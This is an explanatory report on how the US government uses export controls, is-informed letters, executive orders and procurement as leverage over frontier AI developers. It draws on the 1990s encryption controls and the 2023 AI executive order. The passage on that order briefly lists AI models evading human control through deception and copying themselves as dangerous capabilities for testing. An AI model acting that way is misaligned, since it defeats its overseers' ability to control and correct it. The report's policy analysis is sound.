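# Export controls and executive orders as leverage over frontier AI developers, and how long they last

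## The legal tools and who can withdraw them

The United States government has used export controls and executive orders to try to change how companies build and release advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Neither was designed for that purpose, and Congress has passed no law that requires a licence to train or release an AI model. An official who wants a company to delay a release, turn away some users or repair a safeguard therefore has to rely on export law, wartime production law, emergency economic law, government purchasing or an informal request such as a phone call. All of these can give the government leverage, meaning the ability to change a company's conduct by imposing or threatening a burden and offering to remove it. They differ greatly in how fast they work, how much they burden the company and who can withdraw them.

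Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A developer's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most customers of the leading American developers never hold the weights. They use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers and answers their requests. Developers add safeguards so that a hosted model refuses dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them. Jailbreaks are common. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) cites a December 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

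### Export licences

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers civilian goods that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

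An item may need an export licence because of what it is or where it is going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keets a list of controlled items, each with a classification number that determines which destinations require a licence. An unlisted item may still need one if the exporter knows it is going to a forbidden user. One such rule covers military-intelligence uses and users in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a further group of countries. Exporters may apply for a licence under that rule, but BIS starts from a presumption of denial, so in practice the requirement is close to a ban.

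Sharing technology can count as an export even when nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. According to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule covers students, tourists and visiting engineers, but not green-card holders, naturalised citizens or people with refugee or asylum status.

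Export controls on an AI developer would affect its own staff most. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out that a control on weights would barely affect the users of a hosted model, since the weights never leave the company's servers. It would apply to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including the researchers best able to fix the problem that worried the government. Lawyers disagree about whether a foreign customer who types a question into a hosted model also receives an export.

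Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a wilful violation of export controls carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil fine for each violation is up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the maximum generally rises each year with inflation, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*. The Commerce Department can also revoke a company's licences or bar it from exporting any controlled item. A large developer could probably absorb a fine, but an export ban or a prison term for an executive would be much harder to accept.

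### The is-informed letter

Adding a new control to the regulations requires drafting and publication, and the President must notify two congressional committees in advance of any proposed amendment. BIS can act faster under several of its rules, including the one on military intelligence, which allow it to tell an exporter "individually by specific notice" that certain exports now need a licence. Practitioners call this notice an is-informed letter. Arnold & Porter's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024) explains that the letter sets out which items or activities need a licence and how BIS will review applications. A recipient who proceeds without a required licence violates the EAR.

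ECRA already exempts export rules in general from notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and takes objections before adopting it. The letter avoids the delay of that procedure, as Rozenshtein says, but a published export rule generally can too. The letter's advantage over a published rule is that it can be private and addressed to a single recipient. Because it amends no regulation, it apparently requires no advance notice to Congress either. In the government's view, it also does not need the agreement of other departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letter his department had sent Anthropic the month before went through no interagency review, and that the law required none.

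HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS has been using these letters more often, including to the chip designer Nvidia over sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that they often precede broader public restrictions, though some cease to apply instead.

In late May 2025 BIS sent letters to three makers of chip-design software. The letter to Cadence required it to get a licence before supplying its software and related technology to anyone in China, or to a Chinese military end user anywhere, because BIS saw an unacceptable risk of military use (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). Synopsys received its letter on May 29 and another on July 2, 34 days later, which rescinded the restrictions with immediate effect (Synopsys, 2025). Cadence was told the same, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter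 Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) reports, and both companies began restoring their customers' access.

### What a court can still review

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 is the main check on most federal agencies' rules and decisions. It requires notice and comment for most new rules, and it allows people harmed by an agency's decision to ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary or badly reasoned. ECRA exempts actions taken under it from the APA's rulemaking provisions and its chapter on judicial review, with narrow exceptions (50 U.S.C. § 4821). For example, the Commerce Department must still offer a hearing on the record before it imposes a civil penalty.

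The exemption was already in the predecessor statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, which the National Academies described as the only major export control law to escape APA review. This caused concern at the time, and in 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued a formal recommendation, *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings*. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the law in 2018. The reasons for it are clear. A comment period would give foreign buyers several weeks to stock up, and judges are poorly placed to second-guess secret intelligence about where a shipment will end up. Both reasons apply better to a shipment of machine tools than to a dispute with an American company over the quality of its safeguards.

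Despite the exemption, a company or one of its customers can still argue that an order restricts speech in violation of the First Amendment, or takes away property or liberty without the due process that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. They can also argue that the agency has exceeded its authority under the statute. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a suit of this last kind, which an Anthropic customer brought within two weeks of the June 2026 letter. Such claims are harder to win than an ordinary APA case because the challenger has to show that the agency plainly overstepped its powers, not just that it reasoned poorly.

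A company can get a hearing only by disobeying an is-informed letter and risking a fine, because the right to a hearing attaches to the penalty. A measure that lasts 34 days may well end before a judge has ruled on anything.

### Executive orders and the statutes behind them

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies, but it binds a private company only if a statute gives the President, or the agency he instructs, power over that company. The best-known precedent is the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

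So an executive order about AI can tell agencies how to behave, including what to buy and which standards to draft. It can also tell them to use powers that Congress has already given them, in which case the statute binds the company and the order only prompts the agency to act. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, on the evaluation of frontier models, directed agencies to set up a framework that the Congressional Research Service describes as voluntary. The framework could hardly have been mandatory without a statute behind it.

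Executive orders are attractive mainly because they can take effect on signature. The President who signed an order, or any successor, can revoke it just as quickly, in one sentence and without a hearing or a vote. Agency actions taken under the order tend to outlast it. A regulation adopted because of an order, for example, stays in force until the agency repeals it.

A President can base an AI order on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act is best known for letting the government require manufacturers to fill its orders first, but section 705 also lets the President require companies to supply information, and the 2023 executive order on AI relied on this power. The President can use section 705 to make a developer report what it is doing, but not to make it stop. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The penalties under ECRA are much higher.

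Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and has let it lapse twice in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority ratings during a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the few provisions that never expire, and section 705 is not among them. The latest extension came in a stopgap funding law signed in early September 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* summary says the extension ends when the stopgap does, on December 11, 2026 at the latest. A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but limit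 the priority powers to declared emergencies. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but as of August the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) had found no companion bill in the Senate.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is a much stronger law. Once the President has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad, he can use it to block or regulate transactions in which a foreign person has an interest. The Treasury's sanctions office mostly administers the law, and the maximum criminal penalties match ECRA's. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so IEEPA might apply to a hosted model more easily than the export rules do. However, IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers,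 and the sanctions office has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter.

An emergency under IEEPA lapses after a year unless the President renews it. He can also end it early, and Congress can end it by a resolution that he may veto. Renewal is routine, so an emergency can last for many years. When the Export Administration Act expired in 1994, presidents used IEEPA to keep the export regulations in force, with one short break, until Congress passed ECRA in 2018.

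### Buying and asking

The government can also stop buying from a developer. Two procurement statutes let the Defense Department designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which excludes it on security grounds from the department's contracts and from contractors' work on them. The department can withdraw a designation at any time. A court can also strike one down, and the APA applies here in the ordinary way. When the department designated Anthropic under both statutes in 2026, the company challenged both designations. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal judge in California struck down one in August, partly on APA grounds, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. A procurement ban costs the supplier only its business with the government and its contractors, plus any business it loses because of what other customers infer from the ban.

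An informal request has no legal source, so the company decides whether to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has partly formalized such requests. Its 2024 guidance describes three kinds of notice, short of an is-informed letter, in which it names a risky customer or asks an exporter to watch for one. The law firm Arnold & Porter reads these notices as calls to voluntarily stop dealing with the customer or to check more carefully before shipping.

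A government request gets most of its force from the company's knowledge that a letter could follow. On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the export letter to Anthropic, another developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, Mayer Brown reports. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary any pre-release review can be after what happened to Anthropic. The question is fair but hard to settle from outside, because a successful request leaves little record. There is no order that a judge could examine or a later administration could revoke.

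### How to tell whether a measure lasted

If the point of leverage is to make AI development safer, it matters whether the change in conduct outlasts the pressure. Durability here also covers how long a measure was in force, from the day it took effect to the day it stopped, and how it ended. The official who imposed it, a successor, a court, or Congress may have ended it, or it may have expired on a set date. If the official who imposed a measure can drop it at will, it is easy to bargain away, and the company on the other side knows this. Durability also includes whether the government can reimpose the measure and how quickly. An official can reimpose an is-informed letter by signing a new one, while Congress has to vote to renew an expired statute.

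The last part, what conduct outlived the measure, is the hardest to observe. A company may keep a safeguard because it now values it, because customers expect it, or because it fears the measure will return, and these reasons look much the same from outside. The chip-design letters are a simple case. BIS itself ended them after about five weeks and could send new ones at any time. Synopsys and Cadence began restoring access for their Chinese customers as soon as the restrictions were lifted.

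## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

The closest precedent for using export law on an AI developer is the American government's attempt, through most of the 1990s, to limit the encryption that software companies built into their products. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. No law limited the encryption that Americans could use within the country, and Diffie and Landau (2005) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that nobody seriously tried to get one through Congress. Officials instead used export licences, which for several years kept strong encryption out of many products sold in the United States as well as abroad.

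### Short keys

Until the end of 1996 the State Department treated most encryption as a munition, largely on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. An exporter of munitions needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the customer, which a company selling through resellers often could not do. Approval could take weeks or months. Under the law, it also made no difference whether the buyer could get the same product from another country.

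In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department reached a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products using either of two RSA algorithms could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a single 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. According to Diffie and Landau, a 1992 personal computer could crack a 40-bit message in a month or so by the crudest methods. The other times in this table follow from that estimate by multiplication.

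| Key length | Possible keys | Time for one 1992 PC |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | about a month |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion (65,536 times as many) | about 5,500 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 2.6 × 10²⁵ years |

A spy agency with a thousand machines, each ten times as fast as a PC, would get through every 56-bit key in under seven months, so 56 bits would stop a petty thief but not a determined government. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 26 billion years even with a billion machines, each a million times as fast as a PC, so the attacker would have to steal the key or find a flaw in the software.

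The NSA was uncomfortable allowing exports of even 40-bit encryption. Interception equipment has to select within a fraction of a second which messages to record, and even weak encryption would defeat this sorting if enough people used it.

The rule affected products sold at home because manufacturers often made only the weaker version, as Jarvis and Martin point out in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Security is hard to add to a finished product, and building two versions that had to work together was expensive. Foreign customers would also know they were getting second best if the weaker version was sold only abroad.

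Licence statistics show little of this effect. In fiscal year 1998 the Commerce Department received 1,753 applications to export encryption and denied only 13, according to *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, a chapter of its 1999 report to Congress. A company that has already weakened its product to fit the rules has no reason to apply for a licence it expects to be denied.

### The bargain of 1996

The Clinton administration wanted people to have strong encryption that the police could still open. Its first attempt, in 1993, was the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys and left copies of them with federal agencies, for release under a court order. It sold poorly. In 1996 a National Research Council panel requested by Congress recommended loosening export controls and letting companies export 56-bit products easily. By then the administration had revised its plan to let private companies hold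 copies of the keys. It now called the idea "key recovery", and on October 1, 1996, Vice President Al Gore offered the industry a trade.

President Clinton put the trade into effect on November 15 with a memorandum and an executive order. The memorandum moved non-military encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods. Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), set the conditions. It declared that encryption exports could harm national security even where foreign companies sold comparable products, and that the facts about those products could not be disclosed to the public or reviewed in court without revealing secrets. This removed the industry's best argument, because the ordinary rules for civilian goods took foreign supply into account. The order also gave the Justice Department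 a vote on encryption licences. The move to Commerce was not necessarily permanent. Clinton wrote in the memorandum that encryption should return to the munitions list if a new export statute did not allow adequate controls.

The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) published the detailed terms on December 30 in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Under the rule, key recovery meant that officials with legal authority could read a user's messages "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". A company could export key-recovery products of any strength after a single review. It could also export 56-bit products without key recovery during 1997 and 1998 if it submitted a plan to develop or market key-recovery products. The bureau would renew this permission every six months only if the company met the milestones in its plan.

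When the two years ended, the limit for products without key recovery was to fall back to 40 bits. The threat was weaker than it looked because companies could still service the 56-bit products they had already sold and apply for licences to sell more of them to existing customers.

By the end of September 1997, 40 companies had submitted plans, and the bureau had approved 32 and rejected none, according to an annual report that Young (1998) excerpted in *BXA 97 Report on Encryption*. William Reinsch, who headed the bureau, said in a February 1998 speech that it had approved 47 plans and that five were pending. Young (1998) posted the speech to a mailing list in *BXA, UK Ban, McCain-Kerrey*. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, also founded a Key Recovery Alliance in October 1996, which grew to more than fifty members.

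The companies delivered much less than they had planned. Around the time that 32 plans had been approved, only eight companies had submitted key-recovery products for review, and three products had passed. The Commerce Department told Congress in 1999 that its talks with industry had succeeded, citing companies' promotion of "recoverable" technologies. But companies received permission to export 56-bit products in return for a plan, and some had little enthusiasm for carrying it out. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA, told Jarvis and Martin that some members of the alliance had just not wanted to say no to the government, while others wanted to help. Bidzos attacked key recovery in the *New York Times* in September 1997, while his company was still in the alliance.

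The government backed down before the companies did. In September 1998 Gore announced that companies could keep exporting 56-bit products without committing to key recovery. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) abolished the plans and the six-monthly reviews on December 31, the last day of the two-year period.

### Whether code is speech

Three people challenged the controls in court on constitutional grounds, which were almost the only grounds available to them, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained. All three argued that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. If it is, the licence requirement is a prior restraint, a rule that makes speakers get official permission before publishing, and American courts rarely allow such rules.

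Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a short program called Snuffle that showed how to turn a hash function, which reduces data to a short fingerprint, into an encryption system. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, the paper describing it, and even his instructions in English. Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the district court, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's. A stay kept the Commerce rules in force during the appeal.

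On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Bernstein's victory by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The majority compared a cryptographer's use of source code to a mathematician's use of equations. It objected most to the officials' unlimited discretion. Agencies had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but after a referral there was no deadline, and no court could review the result. The majority kept its holding narrow, saying that much software is not expressive at all and offering no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something, and so closer to conduct than to speech.

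The ruling lasted less than five months. On September 30 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but it never did. The government issued new rules in January 2000 and, according to Diffie and Landau, persuaded the court to declare the case moot.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. A district judge ruled against him in July 1998, as the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* recounts. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But the judges said national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would materially reduce it. They didn't rule on the controls themselves, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider under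 the new export rules.

In 1994 Phil Karn asked to export a diskette of the source code printed in Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which was already selling overseas. The State Department classified the diskette as a defence article. Jarvis and Martin report that a judge in Washington dismissed Karn's suit in March 1996, calling the export a political question, and that the Commerce Department refused a new request in November 1997. The 1996 rule exempted printed source code but controlled the same text in electronic form.

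### How the control ended

By 1998 many customers regarded 128 bits, rather than 56, as the proper key length, and they saw no reason to accept less because longer keys cost almost nothing extra. An advisory committee of the President's Export Council reported that year that business buyers treated encryption as a "checklist item" and would not buy software without it. A 1997 survey had counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 from the United States.

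The Commerce Department argued in *Encryption (Section 742.15)* that the controls still served a purpose despite foreign competition, because American companies dominated the software market and their encryption was generally better. But it conceded in the same chapter that few customers checked the quality before buying, and that some foreign sellers used the American controls in their marketing. If customers could not tell good encryption from bad, better quality did little to protect American companies from foreign competitors.

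Key recovery also depended on other governments adopting it, and most would not. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse it and the European Commission rejected it. American diplomats did better in December 1998, when the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to stop controlling mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. The administration hoped members would control anything stronger. Then a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led interception network, and many Europeans concluded that it existed for commercial espionage. European governments became much less willing to restrict encryption for the United States.

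Supporters of the industry in Congress had been pushing the SAFE bill, which would have taken much of the decision away from the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* records that by 1999 the bill had passed five House committees, in versions that contradicted one another. On September 16, with the bill on its way to the House floor, Gore announced that the administration would relax the rules itself. He was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley.

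The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on January 14, 2000, let companies export encryption of any strength to non-government customers, and retail products to governments too, after a technical review. They could ship after 30 days if they had heard nothing. Anyone could post free source code online after notifying the bureau. Foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a deemed-export licence to work on encryption in the United States (USIA, 2000). The rules kept the ban on sales to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and tighter controls on equipment that protects large communications networks, the intelligence agencies' main target. In October 2000 the bureau dropped the 30-day wait for the European Union and eight other countries, after the EU had lifted its own controls on trade with close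 partners.

One explanation for this retreat is that the industry's warnings about lost foreign sales defeated key recovery. Jarvis and Martin reached this conclusion after interviewing eleven former officials, executives and campaigners in 2021. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the White House's interagency committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Reinsch said everybody understood that the policy could not work if the companies did not want it to. This is good evidence, but the sample is small and the interviewees were recalling events more than twenty years old. Jarvis and Martin also date the end of the policy to around late 1997, a year before the government dropped its key-recovery conditions, and say less about why it lifted most of the remaining controls in 2000.

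The evidence that court rulings led the government to relax the controls is weaker. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, told the same researchers that the rulings were the main reason. But McConnell recalled that the policy papers sent to the President never mentioned them, and no final ruling had gone against the government when Gore made his announcement. The lawsuits may still help explain why the new rules were so lenient towards published source code, since losing in the Supreme Court would have been far worse for the government than making a concession.

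Congress probably determined the timing. The SAFE bill never had enough votes to override a veto, but by acting first the administration kept its power to tighten the rules again, which a statute would have removed. Diffie and Landau considered the internet and free software that no single company controlled more important. They add that the armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial products with strong encryption, which companies would not build unless they could export them.

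Commercial pressure seems to have been the decisive factor. Companies with business at stake paid for the lobbying, gave members of Congress a reason to support SAFE, and were unwilling partners in key recovery. The spread of encryption abroad mattered mostly because it made the companies' complaint about the controls believable.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

One lesson of the encryption case for AI is that a government can use export permission to obtain a design change it has no power to order. But if it grants permission in return for a promise to build a safeguard later, the bargain fails if the government is unwilling to revoke that permission, as it was in 1998.

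Export controls are easier to enforce on hosted AI models than they were on encryption software. A customer who had a copy of an encryption program could keep it and pass it on. Philip Zimmermann's free program Pretty Good Privacy spread around the world this way, and a criminal investigation that ended without charges in 1996 did not reverse its spread. The provider of a hosted model can cut off one user or all of them at any time. It can also treat customers differently by account, more cheaply than a software company in the 1990s could maintain two versions of a product. A model whose weights anyone can download is much more like Zimmermann's program, because users can keep and share their copies.

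Key recovery made a product worse for nearly everyone who bought it, especially foreigners who did not want the American government reading their messages. An AI safeguard that blocks help with cyberattacks inconveniences far fewer people, so a developer loses less by agreeing to it. But an order that cut off foreign customers altogether would give AI developers the same objection the encryption industry raised in the 1990s.

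The speech cases are a weak precedent for either side in a dispute over model weights. They concerned code that people write for one another to read, whereas weights are numbers that nobody reads, and the Ninth Circuit did not even decide whether the First Amendment protects object code.

The encryption rules were also public and applied to a whole industry, so Microsoft, RSA and hundreds of smaller companies shared a grievance and had several years to organise around it. An is-informed letter goes to one company, and its competitors may be glad to take its customers.

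## The 2023 executive order on AI and its revocation

Unlike the encryption controls of the 1990s, President Biden's order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, required only information, but it applied to every company training a large enough model, whether or not the company exported anything. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register, nearly all of them instructions to federal agencies on subjects from bank cybersecurity to labels for AI-generated images. The requirements for developers take up a few paragraphs in section 4.2.

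### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports, under the Defense Production Act, from any company developing or showing an intent to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, so a company could not avoid reporting by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

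The company had to describe its current and planned training runs, say who owned and held the model's weights, and explain how it secured both. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and explain what it had done about the problems they found. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself.

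Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on American computers.

The reporting duty allowed a developer to release a model whose tests had gone badly, as long as it reported the results. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, described a stricter standard in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2024). He said the government wanted to know systems were safe before the public got them, and that "companies need to meet that bar".

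### Measuring a training run against the threshold

The order used the amount of computing as a stand-in for danger, because it is hard to know whether a model is dangerous before it exists. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. A cluster counted as large if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second and its machines shared one data centre and a fast network.

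A general-purpose model trained at full speed on a cluster that only just counts as large would reach the threshold after 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the maximum, reaching the threshold would take about 29 days. With a cluster a tenth of the size, it would take about 289 days, so a developer who planned to stop after six months would not have to report the model. The larger cluster, also at 40 percent, would pass the biological threshold in about 42 minutes.

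The threshold was easy to apply because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. But it was only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. The models that fall below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year. The order addressed this by requiring the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly.

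### Who filed

On January 26, 2024, two days before Commerce's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. *Wired* covered the new reporting requirement in *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024). The government never published a list of the companies that answered, and the Act makes their answers confidential. In October 2024, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirmed that developers of the most powerful systems had reported their red-team results, training plans and clusters, but it did not name the developers or give their number.

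The best evidence of how many companies the duty covered comes from a rule that BIS proposed on September 11, 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The duty therefore applied mostly to models that companies were still planning or training, which is when a warning is most useful to a government.

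The proposed rule would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reporting. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it planned within six months to start a training run above 10²⁶ operations or to acquire a large cluster. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. A company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. BIS also proposed to drop the condition that a cluster's machines be in one data centre, which might have stopped companies from avoiding a report by spreading a cluster over several buildings. BIS expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

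### Whether the Act was stretched

Critics objected most to the order's legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, described the order as driven by worries about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, but pointed out that its testing and reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about national defence. Congress wrote the act to keep the armed forces supplied during the Korean War, and they faced no comparable shortage of AI systems in 2023.

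One reply was that presidents had routinely used the Act to oversee American companies, as Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) noted when the order came out. BIS gave a fuller answer in its proposed rule. Section 705 of the Act expressly allows the government to gather information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, which the Act defines to include homeland security. Makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and security software were already building AI into their products. BIS argued that the government therefore needed to know whether the best models would be available to these manufacturers, whether the models worked reliably, and whether an enemy could sabotage them.

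A government might ask any military supplier about availability, reliability and security. Requests for test results on biological weapons are harder to justify in this way, because the results concern what a third party could do with the product. BIS answered that the defence industry has to prepare for adversaries who use these models too.

The government probably had the stronger legal argument. Section 705 lets the President demand whatever information "may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", and BIS regularly surveys other industries under the same power. The critics' stronger objection was to the consequences of this reading, because if the Act covers any technology that the armed forces might want to buy or that an enemy might misuse, it covers most of the economy. No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

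The reports also created a risk, because a file describing how each leading developer protects its weights would be valuable to a thief. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

### The revocation

The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order. President Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The repeal took only one entry in a list in his order *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Biden's order had lasted 448 days, and developers had been required to report for slightly less than a year.

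Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to strengthen American dominance in AI. It directed officials to find agency actions under Biden's order that hindered this policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. It also called for an AI action plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

BIS had not finished its rule by then. It had taken more than ten months to publish the proposal, and the comment period closed only 101 days before the inauguration. A final rule could have outlasted the order, but the proposal was not binding, and BIS does not seem to have issued a final version.

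The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but the government still had the power to collect them. Section 705 remained law, and BIS could run industry surveys under a 2012 executive order that Trump had left in place, so the new administration could have continued collecting reports. It did not reject reporting altogether, since another Trump order (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Developers might have welcomed the standard because it would override conflicting state laws.

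### The testing institute

The US AI Safety Institute survived the order's revocation. The Biden administration had announced it around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. It had no power to compel anyone and tested models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in August 2024, while the order's reporting duty was in force, and by the end of October the institute had finished testing one new model before its release.

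On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI kept testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and began assessing Chinese models. In his statement, published by the Commerce Department, Lutnick also directed CAISI to work regularly with BIS, which put the government's testers in contact with the officials who can require export licences.

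On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the models' underlying capabilities. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put speed ahead of guardrails.

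In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026). The Commerce Department took the May announcement off its website within a week, Rozen reported for Reuters, although NIST's version is still online. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order of June 2, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

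The pause was not complete. The centre's current NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart published early findings on another, Kimi K3. Both are foreign models, however, and Khanna complains that even the reports on Chinese models now leave out propaganda and censorship.

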